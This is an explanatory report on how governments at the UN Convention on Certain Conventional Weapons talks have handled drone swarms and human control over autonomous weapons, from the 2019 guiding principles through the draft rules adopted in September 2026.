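# How governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons address drone swarms and human control

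## The expert group, drone swarms and the 2019 Guiding Principles

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that picks out and attacks a target without a person stepping in. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and for most of that time they have argued about what a person must still do when a machine applies force. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that participants in these debates usually pictured one operator with one weapon or a few. With a drone swarm, however, one person may send out dozens of machines that coordinate among themselves, so the argument about human control becomes partly about how many weapons and strikes one person can answer for.

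### The convention and its rule of consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention provides a general framework, and its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A government that wants rules on autonomous weapons can therefore propose a new protocol. Decisions need consensus, so a single delegation can block a text.

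In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three years of informal meetings they created a Group of Governmental Experts, the expert group, which began work in 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, explain that every party to the convention may take part, and that other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. This group too must adopt its report by consensus, under the mandate reproduced in its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Its task was to explore options and recommend some, a much more limited job than negotiating a treaty. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the vague mandate to the state of the talks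 in 2016, when governments still disagreed about what the problem was.

Nearly everyone in the room argues from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Commanders must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive against the concrete military advantage. They must also take precautions, which include doing "everything feasible" to verify that the law does not protect the target, as Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, summarises the duty, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty on its parties to review new weapons for legality. (A British campaign group that matters a good deal below took its name from that article.)

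### What a swarm is and who steers it

*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) defines a swarm as a group of systems that interact and operate as a collective with a common goal. The systems must coordinate with each other, so fifty drones that attack at once without coordinating are at most what Verbruggen calls a "proto-swarm". The operator steers the swarm, or parts of it, rather than flying each unit.

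She distinguishes four ways of organising command, and the operator's position differs in each. Under centralised control, one leader directs every unit. Under hierarchical coordination, the leader passes tasks down through layers, as in an army. Both arrangements have a central planner, so people can predict fairly well what the group will do. But the group may fail if the enemy destroys the leader, and orders spread slowly, as do reports back up through the layers.

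The remaining two have no leader. In coordination by consensus, the units divide up tasks among themselves, for instance by voting or auction. An operator can set the mission and adjust how units vote, but people cannot easily see the agreement forming, so they have trouble telling how far the swarm has got. In emergent coordination, each unit reacts to its neighbours and surroundings without a group decision, and a pattern results, as with a flock of birds. Nobody has programmed that pattern into any single unit, and engineers struggle to predict which rules for the units will produce which behaviour in the group. Verifying that every drone meets its specification is therefore not enough to verify the swarm. Some of the researchers Verbruggen cites doubt that an operator could reliably abort such a swarm's mission.

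Unfortunately, leaderless swarms appeal to militaries even though their behaviour is the hardest for an operator to predict. They need less bandwidth and have no single point of failure, so they should cope better with jamming and losses.

According to Verbruggen, an operator can influence a swarm by switching between pre-programmed tactics, changing settings such as the distance between units, steering a selected unit, or placing virtual signals to which the units respond. Most of these methods work indirectly, and timing matters. It is sometimes best to do nothing, because repeatedly ordering a half-scattered swarm to regroup can scatter it further.

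In December 2019 she predicted that operational military swarms were a few decades away, and most of the tests she could draw on were simulations or laboratory runs. Four months later Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also called the technology brittle. An expert they interviewed said there was a long way to go before people could intuitively direct close to 250 units, the number a US defence research programme was then pursuing. These estimates are too old to be a guide to today's drones, but they help explain why diplomats in 2019 could treat swarms as a matter for later.

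### Forty drones and one operator

Suppose one operator sends out 40 armed drones, each drone finds one target, and the operator needs 20 seconds to look at each target and approve or refuse the strike. Checking all 40 targets would take 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. If the attack must be over in five minutes, the operator can check only 15. The other 25 drones must either hold their fire or strike targets that nobody has looked at.

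Three operators could make 45 checks in the same time. One operator could cover all 40 at seven and a half seconds each, but that may be too short for a meaningful check. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume an unbroken link, no operator fatigue, and targets that do not change between the check and the strike.

The alternative is to exercise control before launch. A commander sets the area, the time at which the drones must stop, the kinds of target and perhaps a maximum number of strikes, then lets the swarm operate on its own. One decision can lead to forty strikes without anyone reviewing each target. Whether this counts as control depends on how well the commander could foresee what the drones would encounter, which is much easier for tanks in empty desert over the next five minutes than for vehicles in a town over a whole day.

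Control of this second kind was already in use. Delegations at the 2018 session heard about an anti-tank artillery system whose human role, according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, ends with the choice of target area. The warhead carries two munitions with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. They strike if they detect a target and otherwise self-destruct, and nobody can recall them after release. The system had been operational for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead. Two munitions over one small area are a much smaller operation than forty drones, but the commander's control takes the same form.

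The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, examined both kinds of control in a working paper for the group, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The ICRC wrote that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so. With forty drones and five minutes, a supervisor would clearly be short of time and probably of awareness too. The ICRC also warned that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, so having enough time does not guarantee effective supervision. In its view, limits on task, area and duration make the consequences of an attack more predictable, but machine learning brings back some of the unpredictability that the limits were meant to remove.

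### Meaningful human control over individual attacks

The best-known standard is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase coined by the campaign group Article 36. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the discussion, and people of very different opinions took it up. In a background paper for the April 2016 meeting of experts, Article 36 began from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who merely presses "fire" when a computer prompts, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any real sense. "Meaningful" sets the threshold somewhere above that, and the group deliberately left governments to define the word.

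The word "attacks" matters more for swarms. IHL places its duties on people, who must make the legal judgements about each attack, namely what the objective is, what advantage it offers and what harm to civilians may follow. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. The forty strikes in the example might therefore be one attack, and a single well-informed decision at launch could satisfy the standard. If they are forty separate attacks, an operator who checks only fifteen has failed it.

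Article 36 warned that if autonomous weapons led commanders to treat ever larger actions as one "attack", a whole operation might be judged lawful on its broad expected results even if some strikes within it were unlawful. The group therefore insisted that an attack must be limited in space, time or concept, and that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without fresh human judgement. It also reasoned that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operation means less control. Moyes (2019), in *Statement on human control to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons*, likewise argued on behalf of Article 36 that limits on area and duration matter because whoever activates such a system does not know exactly where and when it will apply force. In an April 2018 statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), a wider coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots,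 had asked for human control over target selection and engagement in each individual attack. None of these statements gives a rule for deciding where one attack stops and the next begins.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought the focus on the final decision to attack was too narrow. Planners, analysts and commanders at several levels influence who is attacked long before an operator becomes involved. Direct control of every unit in a swarm would be impossible and would defeat the purpose of having one, so human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli did not accept that humans must lose control when machines coordinate among themselves. This is a reasonable correction, but it makes limits on an attack more important because each human decision covers more strikes.

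In March 2019 Article 36 addressed swarms directly. The notice for its paper *Swarms* (2019) mentioned fears of "essentially unlimited numbers" of armed mini-drones and of "scalable weapons of mass destruction". The full paper, reprinted in *Envisioning Sustainable Security* (2020), is more measured and more useful. It compares plans to saturate an area with small explosive drones to the practices that led governments to restrict cluster munitions and landmines, and raises the concern that children may find drones that failed to explode. It notes that lawyers disagreed about whether some small drones were aircraft, missiles or munitions. It also describes a proposal by the researcher Maziar Homayounnejad for technical standards, which could include a cap on the size of a swarm. Homayounnejad conceded that such measures might conflict with the aim of making explosive drones cheaply and in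 huge numbers.

Even so, Article 36 did not ask for separate negotiations on swarms. It expected rules on autonomous weapons and armed drones to deal with much of the problem, and said that arms control forums had not yet focused on swarms.

### What governments put on record about swarms

The record on swarms up to 2019 is thin. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that they had come up in the CCW only "marginally". They quote the chair's summary of the 2016 meeting of experts, which says that future attacks would probably involve swarms with complementary abilities rather than a single system. According to the summary, if swarms multiplied force in this way, it would be uncertain how people would keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not attribute either remark to a country. During the CCW parties' meeting in 2017, campaigners released *Slaughterbots*,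 a fictional film about small killer drones.

In April 2018 a delegation asked Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian robotics professor speaking as an independent expert, how to ensure meaningful human control over "swarm tactics". The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) does not name the delegation. Pshikhopov had cited the P-700 Granit, an anti-ship missile of the 1980s, to argue that group control by "intelligent technology" is effective, and had acknowledged that it is hard to find an operator for every weapon in a group. He saw this difficulty as a reason to hand more over to the machines, and added that human error caused a tenth of all losses of unmanned systems. The summary of his remarks contains no direct answer to the delegation's question.

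The word "swarm" does not appear in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Chairs condense days of speeches into a few pages, so some delegation may well have raised the subject. But these official summaries do not attribute a position on swarms to any named government. Meanwhile, governments in the talks were reported to be investing in swarms. In March 2019, the month of the group's first session that year, the United Kingdom announced millions of pounds for "swarm squadrons", and Article 36 listed the United States and China among the other reported investors.

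### The eleven principles

What the group did agree on was a set of general principles. It had drawn up ten "possible" guiding principles in 2018. In 2019 it struck out "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, and the CCW parties adopted the set that November. They bind nobody in law. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reprint them with their letters:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, autonomous ones included.
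- (b) Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This holds across a weapon's whole life cycle.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including by operating the systems within a responsible chain of human command and control.
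- (e) States must determine, in line with their existing obligations, whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
- (f) Developers and buyers should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should form part of design, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology might help to uphold IHL.
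- (i) Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, balancing military necessity against humanitarian considerations.

These principles leave some questions about the forty drones open. Under (b), the commander is equally responsible whether they approve forty strikes one by one or make a single decision to launch. Principle (c) comes closest to addressing control, but it allows human-machine interaction to "take various forms" and occur at various stages of the weapon's life. The quality and extent of that interaction depend on the operational context and on the capabilities of "the weapons system as a whole", and the text does not specify whether the whole is one drone or all forty. The legal review under (e) faces the problem Verbruggen described,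 since testing each drone does not test the group. Austria objected more generally that each state conducts reviews at its own discretion, so they create no common standard.

Nowhere do the principles set a number of weapons per operator, a number of strikes per decision or a minimum time for checking a target. (The number of engagements, meaning single uses of force against a target, entered the group's draft rules only later.)

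That openness largely explains why every delegation could accept the principles. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed in 2018 that the group negotiate a binding instrument. The Non-Aligned Movement and a group of African states also wanted binding law, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported, and the African group wanted to ban weapons outside human control. Austria, Brazil and Mexico also held that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force. These governments could read (b) as a foundation for a treaty. Others in the group thought existing IHL was sufficient and could read (a) as confirming that. Russia and the United States argued that autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the law, for instance by being more precise, and (h) allowed for that possibility. A preamble made the list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so no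 delegation gave up its position by agreeing.

The wording on control was harder to agree on. Most states spoke of "human control". The United States preferred "human judgement", which is close to the language of its own military directive, and Australia joined it in objecting that people could read "control" in contradictory ways. The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the United States' insistence, despite criticism from Brazil and others. Part of the objection is sound, as the two kinds of control in the drone example suggest, but "interaction", the term in principle (c), is even vaguer.

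The debate over terms reflected a practical disagreement that bears directly on swarms. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, some delegations in 2019 called for direct human control in both design and use, and several thought control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others replied that many existing weapons do not allow real-time supervision and that every weapon has a point after which nobody can stop it. Several delegations considered limits on duration and range relevant. One view was that human judgement must come reasonably close in time to the attack, but nobody specified how close.

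Principle (k) was easier to accept because it describes the CCW as "an" appropriate framework, which does not exclude others. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was already reminding governments that they could act outside it. Governments kept the talks in the CCW for the time being and gave the group 2020 and 2021 to work on a "normative and operational framework". Proposals to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest began to develop during those two years.

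## Proposals to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, 2020 to 2024

The expert group's two years ended without an agreed framework. Boulanin writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that in 2021 Russia and a handful of other delegations, notably India and Cuba, opposed most of the draft report. The chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could issue it only as a summary on his own responsibility. Many delegations had wanted the CCW's Review Conference that December to adopt a political commitment on autonomous weapons, but it only renewed the group's mandate, with minor changes. Sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, issued a joint statement condemning abuse of the consensus rule, referring to Russia without naming it.

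Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks before the March 2022 session, and two days into the five-day meeting delegates were still arguing over whether and how to hold it. The new chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, eventually made the session informal so that delegates could discuss substance. Russia used up much of the July session on procedural questions, often about the participation of campaign groups. The Group of Governmental Experts (2022) listed its options in that session's report, from legally binding instruments to no further legal measures, but chose none.

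However, governments submitted ten working papers that year, and Boulanin found that their positions had moved closer together. Most could now accept a "two-tier" approach as one way to proceed.

### Two tiers and the tests for dividing them

Under a two-tier approach, governments would prohibit some autonomous weapons and put limits and requirements on the rest. The CCW already has protocols that mix bans with restrictions, such as the one on mines. But in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bruun (2024) found that governments had not settled how the tiers should fit together. Some would separate bans from restrictions. Others would put bans and limits in one tier and positive duties in the other, separate development from use, or separate "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons.

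The proposals also use different tests to decide what to ban. Bulgaria (2024) would prohibit autonomous weapons that do not comply with IHL and regulate the rest. Few weapons would fail that test everywhere, because a swarm that cannot tell military vehicles from civilian ones may still be lawful in a desert with no civilian vehicles. A test of human control could ban the same swarm even there if nobody can supervise or stop it. Austria, Palestine and the ICRC add a test based on the target, under which autonomous weapons must never attack people. A swarm built to attack soldiers would therefore be illegal even if an operator watched it closely.

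### Five proposals compared

Texts from 2022 and 2023 cover most of the range of proposals. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), from Argentina and 10 other states, is already written as a treaty. Its sponsors, most of them Latin American, came out of a group that formed in 2021 with six states and grew to thirteen by the end of that year, according to SIPRI. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) also seeks binding law. The *Working paper* (2022) from Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden sets out commitments in two tiers and leaves their legal form open. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones.

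The group of states that includes the United States proposed voluntary principles and good practices in 2022. A year later, it adopted the language of prohibition in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), by the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Human role | Limits on number, area or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
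| Argentina and 10 other states, 2022 | Weapons designed to attack outside meaningful human control whose use also breaks IHL or offends the public conscience | Meaningful human control throughout the weapon's life, with power to supervise and abort | None |
| Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022 | Fully autonomous lethal weapons "completely outside human control" and a responsible chain of command | Appropriate human control; approval of major changes to the mission; deactivation where feasible | Area and duration, varying with context |
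| China, 2022 | Weapons that have all five of its "unacceptable" characteristics | Human control always, with power to suspend at any time | None |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2023 | Weapons designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive harm, or to act outside the responsibility of commanders and operators | Commanders and operators apply IHL and remain responsible | Duration, area and scale, as precautions to consider |
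| Pakistan, 2023 | Weapons without human control over the decision to use force, and those with unpredictable or unlawful effects | Control over that decision; power to interrupt at every stage | Scope and scale, including time and area |

None of the five proposals uses the word "swarm", or uses "number" to refer to weapons or strikes. The word "scale" appears in two of them, Pakistan's and the draft articles of the US-led group. No sponsor suggested a maximum number of drones per operator or strikes per decision.

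### What the rules would require of forty drones

The proposals do not mention swarms, so how they apply to swarms depends on their general clauses. Draft Protocol VI defines meaningful human control partly as the ability of operators to "effectively supervise any weapon" and to abort its operation. If each drone counts as a weapon, one operator would struggle to meet this standard with forty drones. If the whole swarm counts as one weapon, a good overview and a single abort command might be enough.

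The ban in Draft Protocol VI also has two conditions: a weapon must be outside meaningful human control, and its use must violate IHL or the public conscience. The ban would therefore not cover a swarm outside such control if its use complied with both. A separate clause closes most of this gap by requiring each party to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomous functions. A government that lost control of such a swarm would break this duty, but the ban on development, ownership and transfer would still not apply to the swarm.

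A swarm could more easily avoid the ban proposed by the seven European states, which covers only weapons "completely" outside human control. A swarm does not meet that description if a commander chooses the target area and launches it. The second tier of their proposal would restrict swarms more, because it requires limits on area and time, and human approval for any substantial change in the mission. Drones could probably divide up the tanks in one valley among themselves without new approval, but they would need it to move on to the next valley. Operators must also be able to switch the weapon off if necessary, "unless technically not feasible". That exception could be broad, because leaderless swarms are valued partly for their ability to keep working when the enemy jams their links.

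Ireland welcomed prohibitions on systems it called "beyond the pale" but warned the expert group against implying that these prohibitions would be enough, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 8*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

A partly different set of European states sponsored a new paper in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists them as Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. Norway described the paper as a contribution on elements of an instrument, and said these elements should clarify the limits already in IHL in a form suitable for a binding treaty. France (2024) suggested an additional CCW protocol that would preserve "sufficient human control".

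Pakistan proposes the strictest rules of the five. Its second tier would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places with no civilians. A human would have to be able to interrupt the weapons at any time, and would have to approve any change of target type or situation. These rules would still allow forty drones to attack forty tanks in an empty desert, provided the designers had built in some limit on scale, but Pakistan does not specify how low that limit should be. It pursued the idea of a binding instrument in another paper in 2024.

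In the draft articles, by contrast, the six states treat limits on duration, area and scale as measures for developers to consider, and give self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms as examples. Commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for "the use of the weapon system". The relevant facts may include how many lawful targets the weapon could meet in its area and operating time. This makes the commander think about the whole operation, which is useful with a swarm. But it also allows one assessment to cover forty strikes, the kind of broad judgement that Article 36 warned about in 2016.

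In January 2024, SIPRI brought government lawyers, policy advisers and other specialists to Stockholm to test how they would draw such limits for imaginary weapons. One of these, the Alpha-100, could loiter for two hours, had a stated range of 20 square kilometres, and could attack tanks without any link to its operator. Bruun reports that most participants tolerated this where no civilians were present. They disagreed when the targets were pick-up trucks in military use and civilians might be nearby. More than half said that nobody should ever design or use an autonomous weapon for such targets. Others thought strict limits on surroundings, duration, scale and scope could make it acceptable.

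The basic Alpha-100 had an accuracy of 85 per cent. If this means that 15 in every hundred strikes go wrong, forty of these munitions would produce six bad strikes on average. But they might all fail together if they share a software fault, so an average from tests of single munitions is a poor guide to the worst case.

### Why China's ban would miss most swarms

China suggests a legal ban on autonomous weapons that have all five of these characteristics:

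- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination once the weapon has started;
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

A swarm of forty armed drones would meet the requirement of lethality, and it might meet that of autonomy if nobody intervened after launch. But any one of three features would take it out of the banned class. The first is a working abort command. The second is an instruction to attack only tanks, because the drones then no longer kill regardless of target. The third is software that stays fixed after launch, even if the swarm behaves in ways its operator did not foresee, because emergent behaviour of the sort Verbruggen described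 can occur without any drone having learned anything.

A swarm escapes the ban if it lacks any one of the five characteristics, and armed forces have little use for a weapon that kills regardless of target. China describes its list as "including but not limited to" these five, but if further characteristics also had to be present, they would narrow the ban even more.

Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* likewise notes that a system that does not meet all five criteria may incorporate autonomy if it has "appropriate" human involvement. Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* call the threshold "extremely high". The Chinese delegates they interviewed disagreed that the definition was narrow, and expected that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. China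 says it avoids a general prohibition because one might undermine legitimate defence and peaceful uses of the technology.

China's rule for "acceptable" weapons is demanding by comparison, since people must be able to suspend them "at any time". A swarm that loses contact under jamming would fail this requirement, as would the anti-tank munitions presented to the expert group in 2018, which nobody can recall after release. Yet both attack selected targets, so neither would count as unacceptable. China does not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither class, and it lets each country choose the specific measures for acceptable ones.

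### New law or existing law

These differences stem from a disagreement about whether IHL is enough. Russia has held most firmly that it is. Boulanin places Russia's 2022 paper on the application of international law among the proposals that treat IHL as sufficient and offer voluntary measures to support compliance. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, Russia still refused in July 2022 to accept that any new rules or prohibitions were necessary. It submitted another paper on its "approaches" to the issue in 2024.

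The US-led group also thinks existing law covers the weapons, but it was willing to write down what that law requires. Its draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". Their sponsors argue that IHL already prohibits attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot be used lawfully, so the useful work is in testing, training, legal reviews and clear orders. They also think autonomy could protect civilians. One article provides that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution, for instance where it would be more precise than the alternative, and a broad ban would remove that option. The head of the US delegation repeatedly said in 2022 that "form should follow function", meaning that governments should agree on the content before deciding whether to put it in a treaty.

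Pakistan replies that IHL relies on human judgement, which software cannot replace, and that national weapons reviews differ from country to country and cannot be verified by others. It also warns of dangers that IHL does not address, namely that states may go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers, and that fast autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis before anyone intends it. The Philippines, a sponsor of Draft Protocol VI, also has a moral reason. In a statement published by the Philippine Mission in Geneva, its ambassador spoke of preventing machines from "reducing humans to mere data sets". The *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), sponsored by Argentina and nine other states, adds that codifying and developing the law is the purpose of the CCW.

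A swarm can be more precise than a crewed aircraft and still hit more wrong targets. Suppose an aircraft makes ten strikes and two hit the wrong target, while a swarm makes forty and four hit the wrong target. The swarm has half the error rate but makes twice as many errors. If the commander would have attacked all forty targets anyway, the swarm is clearly better, because the aircraft would have made eight errors. But if the commander attacks more targets only because drones make it cheap, civilians may be worse off. IHL restrains each attack, but it has never capped the number of lawful attacks in a war.

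There is thus a reasonable case for a new rule on scale, but the governments most committed to new law did not always make it. The sponsors of Draft Protocol VI included no limit on area, duration or scale, while the US-led group, which wanted no new obligations, mentioned all three. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) found from interviews with diplomats and campaigners that the debate can falsely look like a simple choice for or against a treaty, because governments rarely voice their more nuanced considerations.

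### The wording agreed in May 2023

The expert group agreed on some substantive points in May 2023, after removing observer states, international organisations and campaigners from the room on the last day at Russia's insistence. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* quotes the main conclusion, which rules out using these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with" IHL. Article 36 called this circular. The group's report also states that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", as the ICRC later pointed out in a submission to the UN Secretary-General.

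The group agreed that states should, "where necessary", limit the types of target a system can engage, the duration and geographical scope of its operation, and "the scale of operations of the weapons system". Article 36 considered this the only significant content in the group's report.

The US-led group's draft articles had included almost the same list two months earlier, as precautions to consider in design and use. Pakistan's proposed treaty had made limits on time, area and scale obligatory. Both could therefore support the wording. Supporters of a treaty gained agreed language that negotiators could later turn into firm limits, while governments content with existing law could read it as a description of what careful commanders already do. Even Russia could join the consensus, because the report created no new legal duty and left each state to judge when a limit was necessary.

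Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* objected to this discretion and said the paragraph arguably weakened existing law. It has a point about targets, because the ban on attacking civilians applies whether or not a government thinks a limit necessary. But according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group also reaffirmed that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life. The agreed wording would be hard for the commander with forty drones to apply because it gives no measure of scale. A limit might apply to the number of drones launched, strikes made or targets available, and a government could choose whichever constrained it least.

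## The draft rules of 2024 to 2026 and what they would mean for a swarm

For a time, the expert group's draft rules included a measure of scale. Under the version of 18 December 2025, states were to limit "the number of engagements that LAWS [lethal autonomous weapon systems] can undertake autonomously". The chair proposed deleting those words in August 2026, and delegations argued about them on 1 September. The report that the group adopted on 4 September very probably omits them.

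### From the first draft to the final report

For 2024 to 2026, the CCW parties gave the group the new task of agreeing by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a treaty, a political declaration or neither. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it. He later described the process to a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes.

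An early version of the draft rules described an autonomous weapon simply as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed this in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a sign that governments were converging.

The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was much fuller and followed the two-tier pattern. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. For the remaining weapons, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures including:

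- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the scale of the operation, meaning the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- timely deactivation, or mechanisms by which the system destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

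The word "swarm" does not appear in the December text.

By the summer of 2026 the chair had dropped the last of these measures. On 3 September he also removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, he said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the cut. Without that paragraph, the rules on unlawful weapons deal mainly with their use, so a government could follow them and still build and sell a swarm too unpredictable for anyone to use lawfully.

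The group adopted its report late on 4 September, after the chair had stopped the clock so that talks could continue past the deadline. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) described the result as an agreement among all 128 parties. The elements create no legal obligations of their own.

### The argument over the number of engagements

The chair said he removed the reference to the number of engagements because he wanted a shorter text and because delegations disagreed on whether they needed it when the same clause already limited the scale of the operation. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic, unofficial transcripts, records the debate.

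Türkiye came closest to mentioning swarms when it supported the deletion, arguing that planners cannot usefully set such a figure beforehand for some operations, including "coordinated multi-platform operations". Czechia pointed out that a system facing many incoming threats may need to engage many of them within a very short time. It argued that compliance with IHL depends on an operation's circumstances and expected effects, and that a number alone is a poor measure of either. Spain agreed with Czechia, while Germany and South Korea thought the limit on scale was enough. Italy and Denmark also welcomed the deletion.

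Egypt wanted the phrase back because it was one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Ireland valued it because it limited how long a system could continue based on one human decision. Portugal and Mexico also objected to the loss, and Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC joined them that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. Norway accepted that "scale" already covered engagements but wanted the text to be as concrete as possible. It suggested requiring a system to stop after a certain number of engagements until a human reauthorised it. None of these delegations used the word "swarm".

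Czechia's objection would be strong against a universal maximum, but the December text did not set one. Under that text, a commander could have authorised two hundred engagements against missiles when defending a ship, and only five against vehicles near a village. Türkiye is right that nobody can know in advance how many targets a group of drones will find. To set a cap, though, a commander only needs to decide how many strikes to accept before a person looks at the situation again.

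China proposed a much larger cut, keeping only the limit on types of target, because it found limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive. A commander with forty drones would have to specify a type of target, such as armoured vehicles, but the clause would not cover how many could be attacked, where or for how long.

When the chair presented his revised draft on 3 September, he described what appears to be the clause on limits as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which mentions targets, duration, area and scale but not engagements. He did not announce that he had restored the number of engagements. The public debate therefore suggests that the draft kept "scale" but not the number of engagements, though it does not completely settle the matter because the remaining bargaining over these paragraphs took place in informal meetings.

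### What counts as one system

Even with a limit on the number of engagements, the effect would have depended on what governments counted as a system. Suppose a commander allows ten engagements per system, and a swarm has forty drones with one warhead each. If the whole swarm is one system, it can make ten strikes, and the other thirty drones must wait for a new authorisation. If each drone is a system, all forty can strike, because none can use more than one of its ten engagements. Even a cap of one engagement per system would then allow forty strikes.

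Italy opposed the numerical limit, warning that it could lead to "the proliferation of systems", presumably because a commander could get around it by sending more of them. This is a fair criticism of a cap on each system, but a cap on the whole operation would avoid the problem.

The definition of an autonomous weapon did not settle whether a swarm is one weapon or many. The December text described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of technological components and at least one weapon, able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Forty drones that share information and divide up targets could fit this description as a group, but so could a single drone that can find and attack a vehicle by itself.

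By June 2026 the chair had moved the words "functionally integrated" so that they described only the technological components, according to the version quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Israel still thought the phrase was ambiguous and potentially too broad. The chair then suggested referring to components that "operate together", which Israel called a positive step and Germany considered simpler. South Africa liked the new wording because it covered functions that a weapon performs as part of a wider set of systems.

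These delegations were not discussing swarms, so the consequence for swarms is inferred from the wording. "Operate together" would make it easier to treat forty coordinating drones as one system, because coordination distinguishes a swarm from forty separate drones. But a government could still count each drone separately whenever that made a limit easier to meet.

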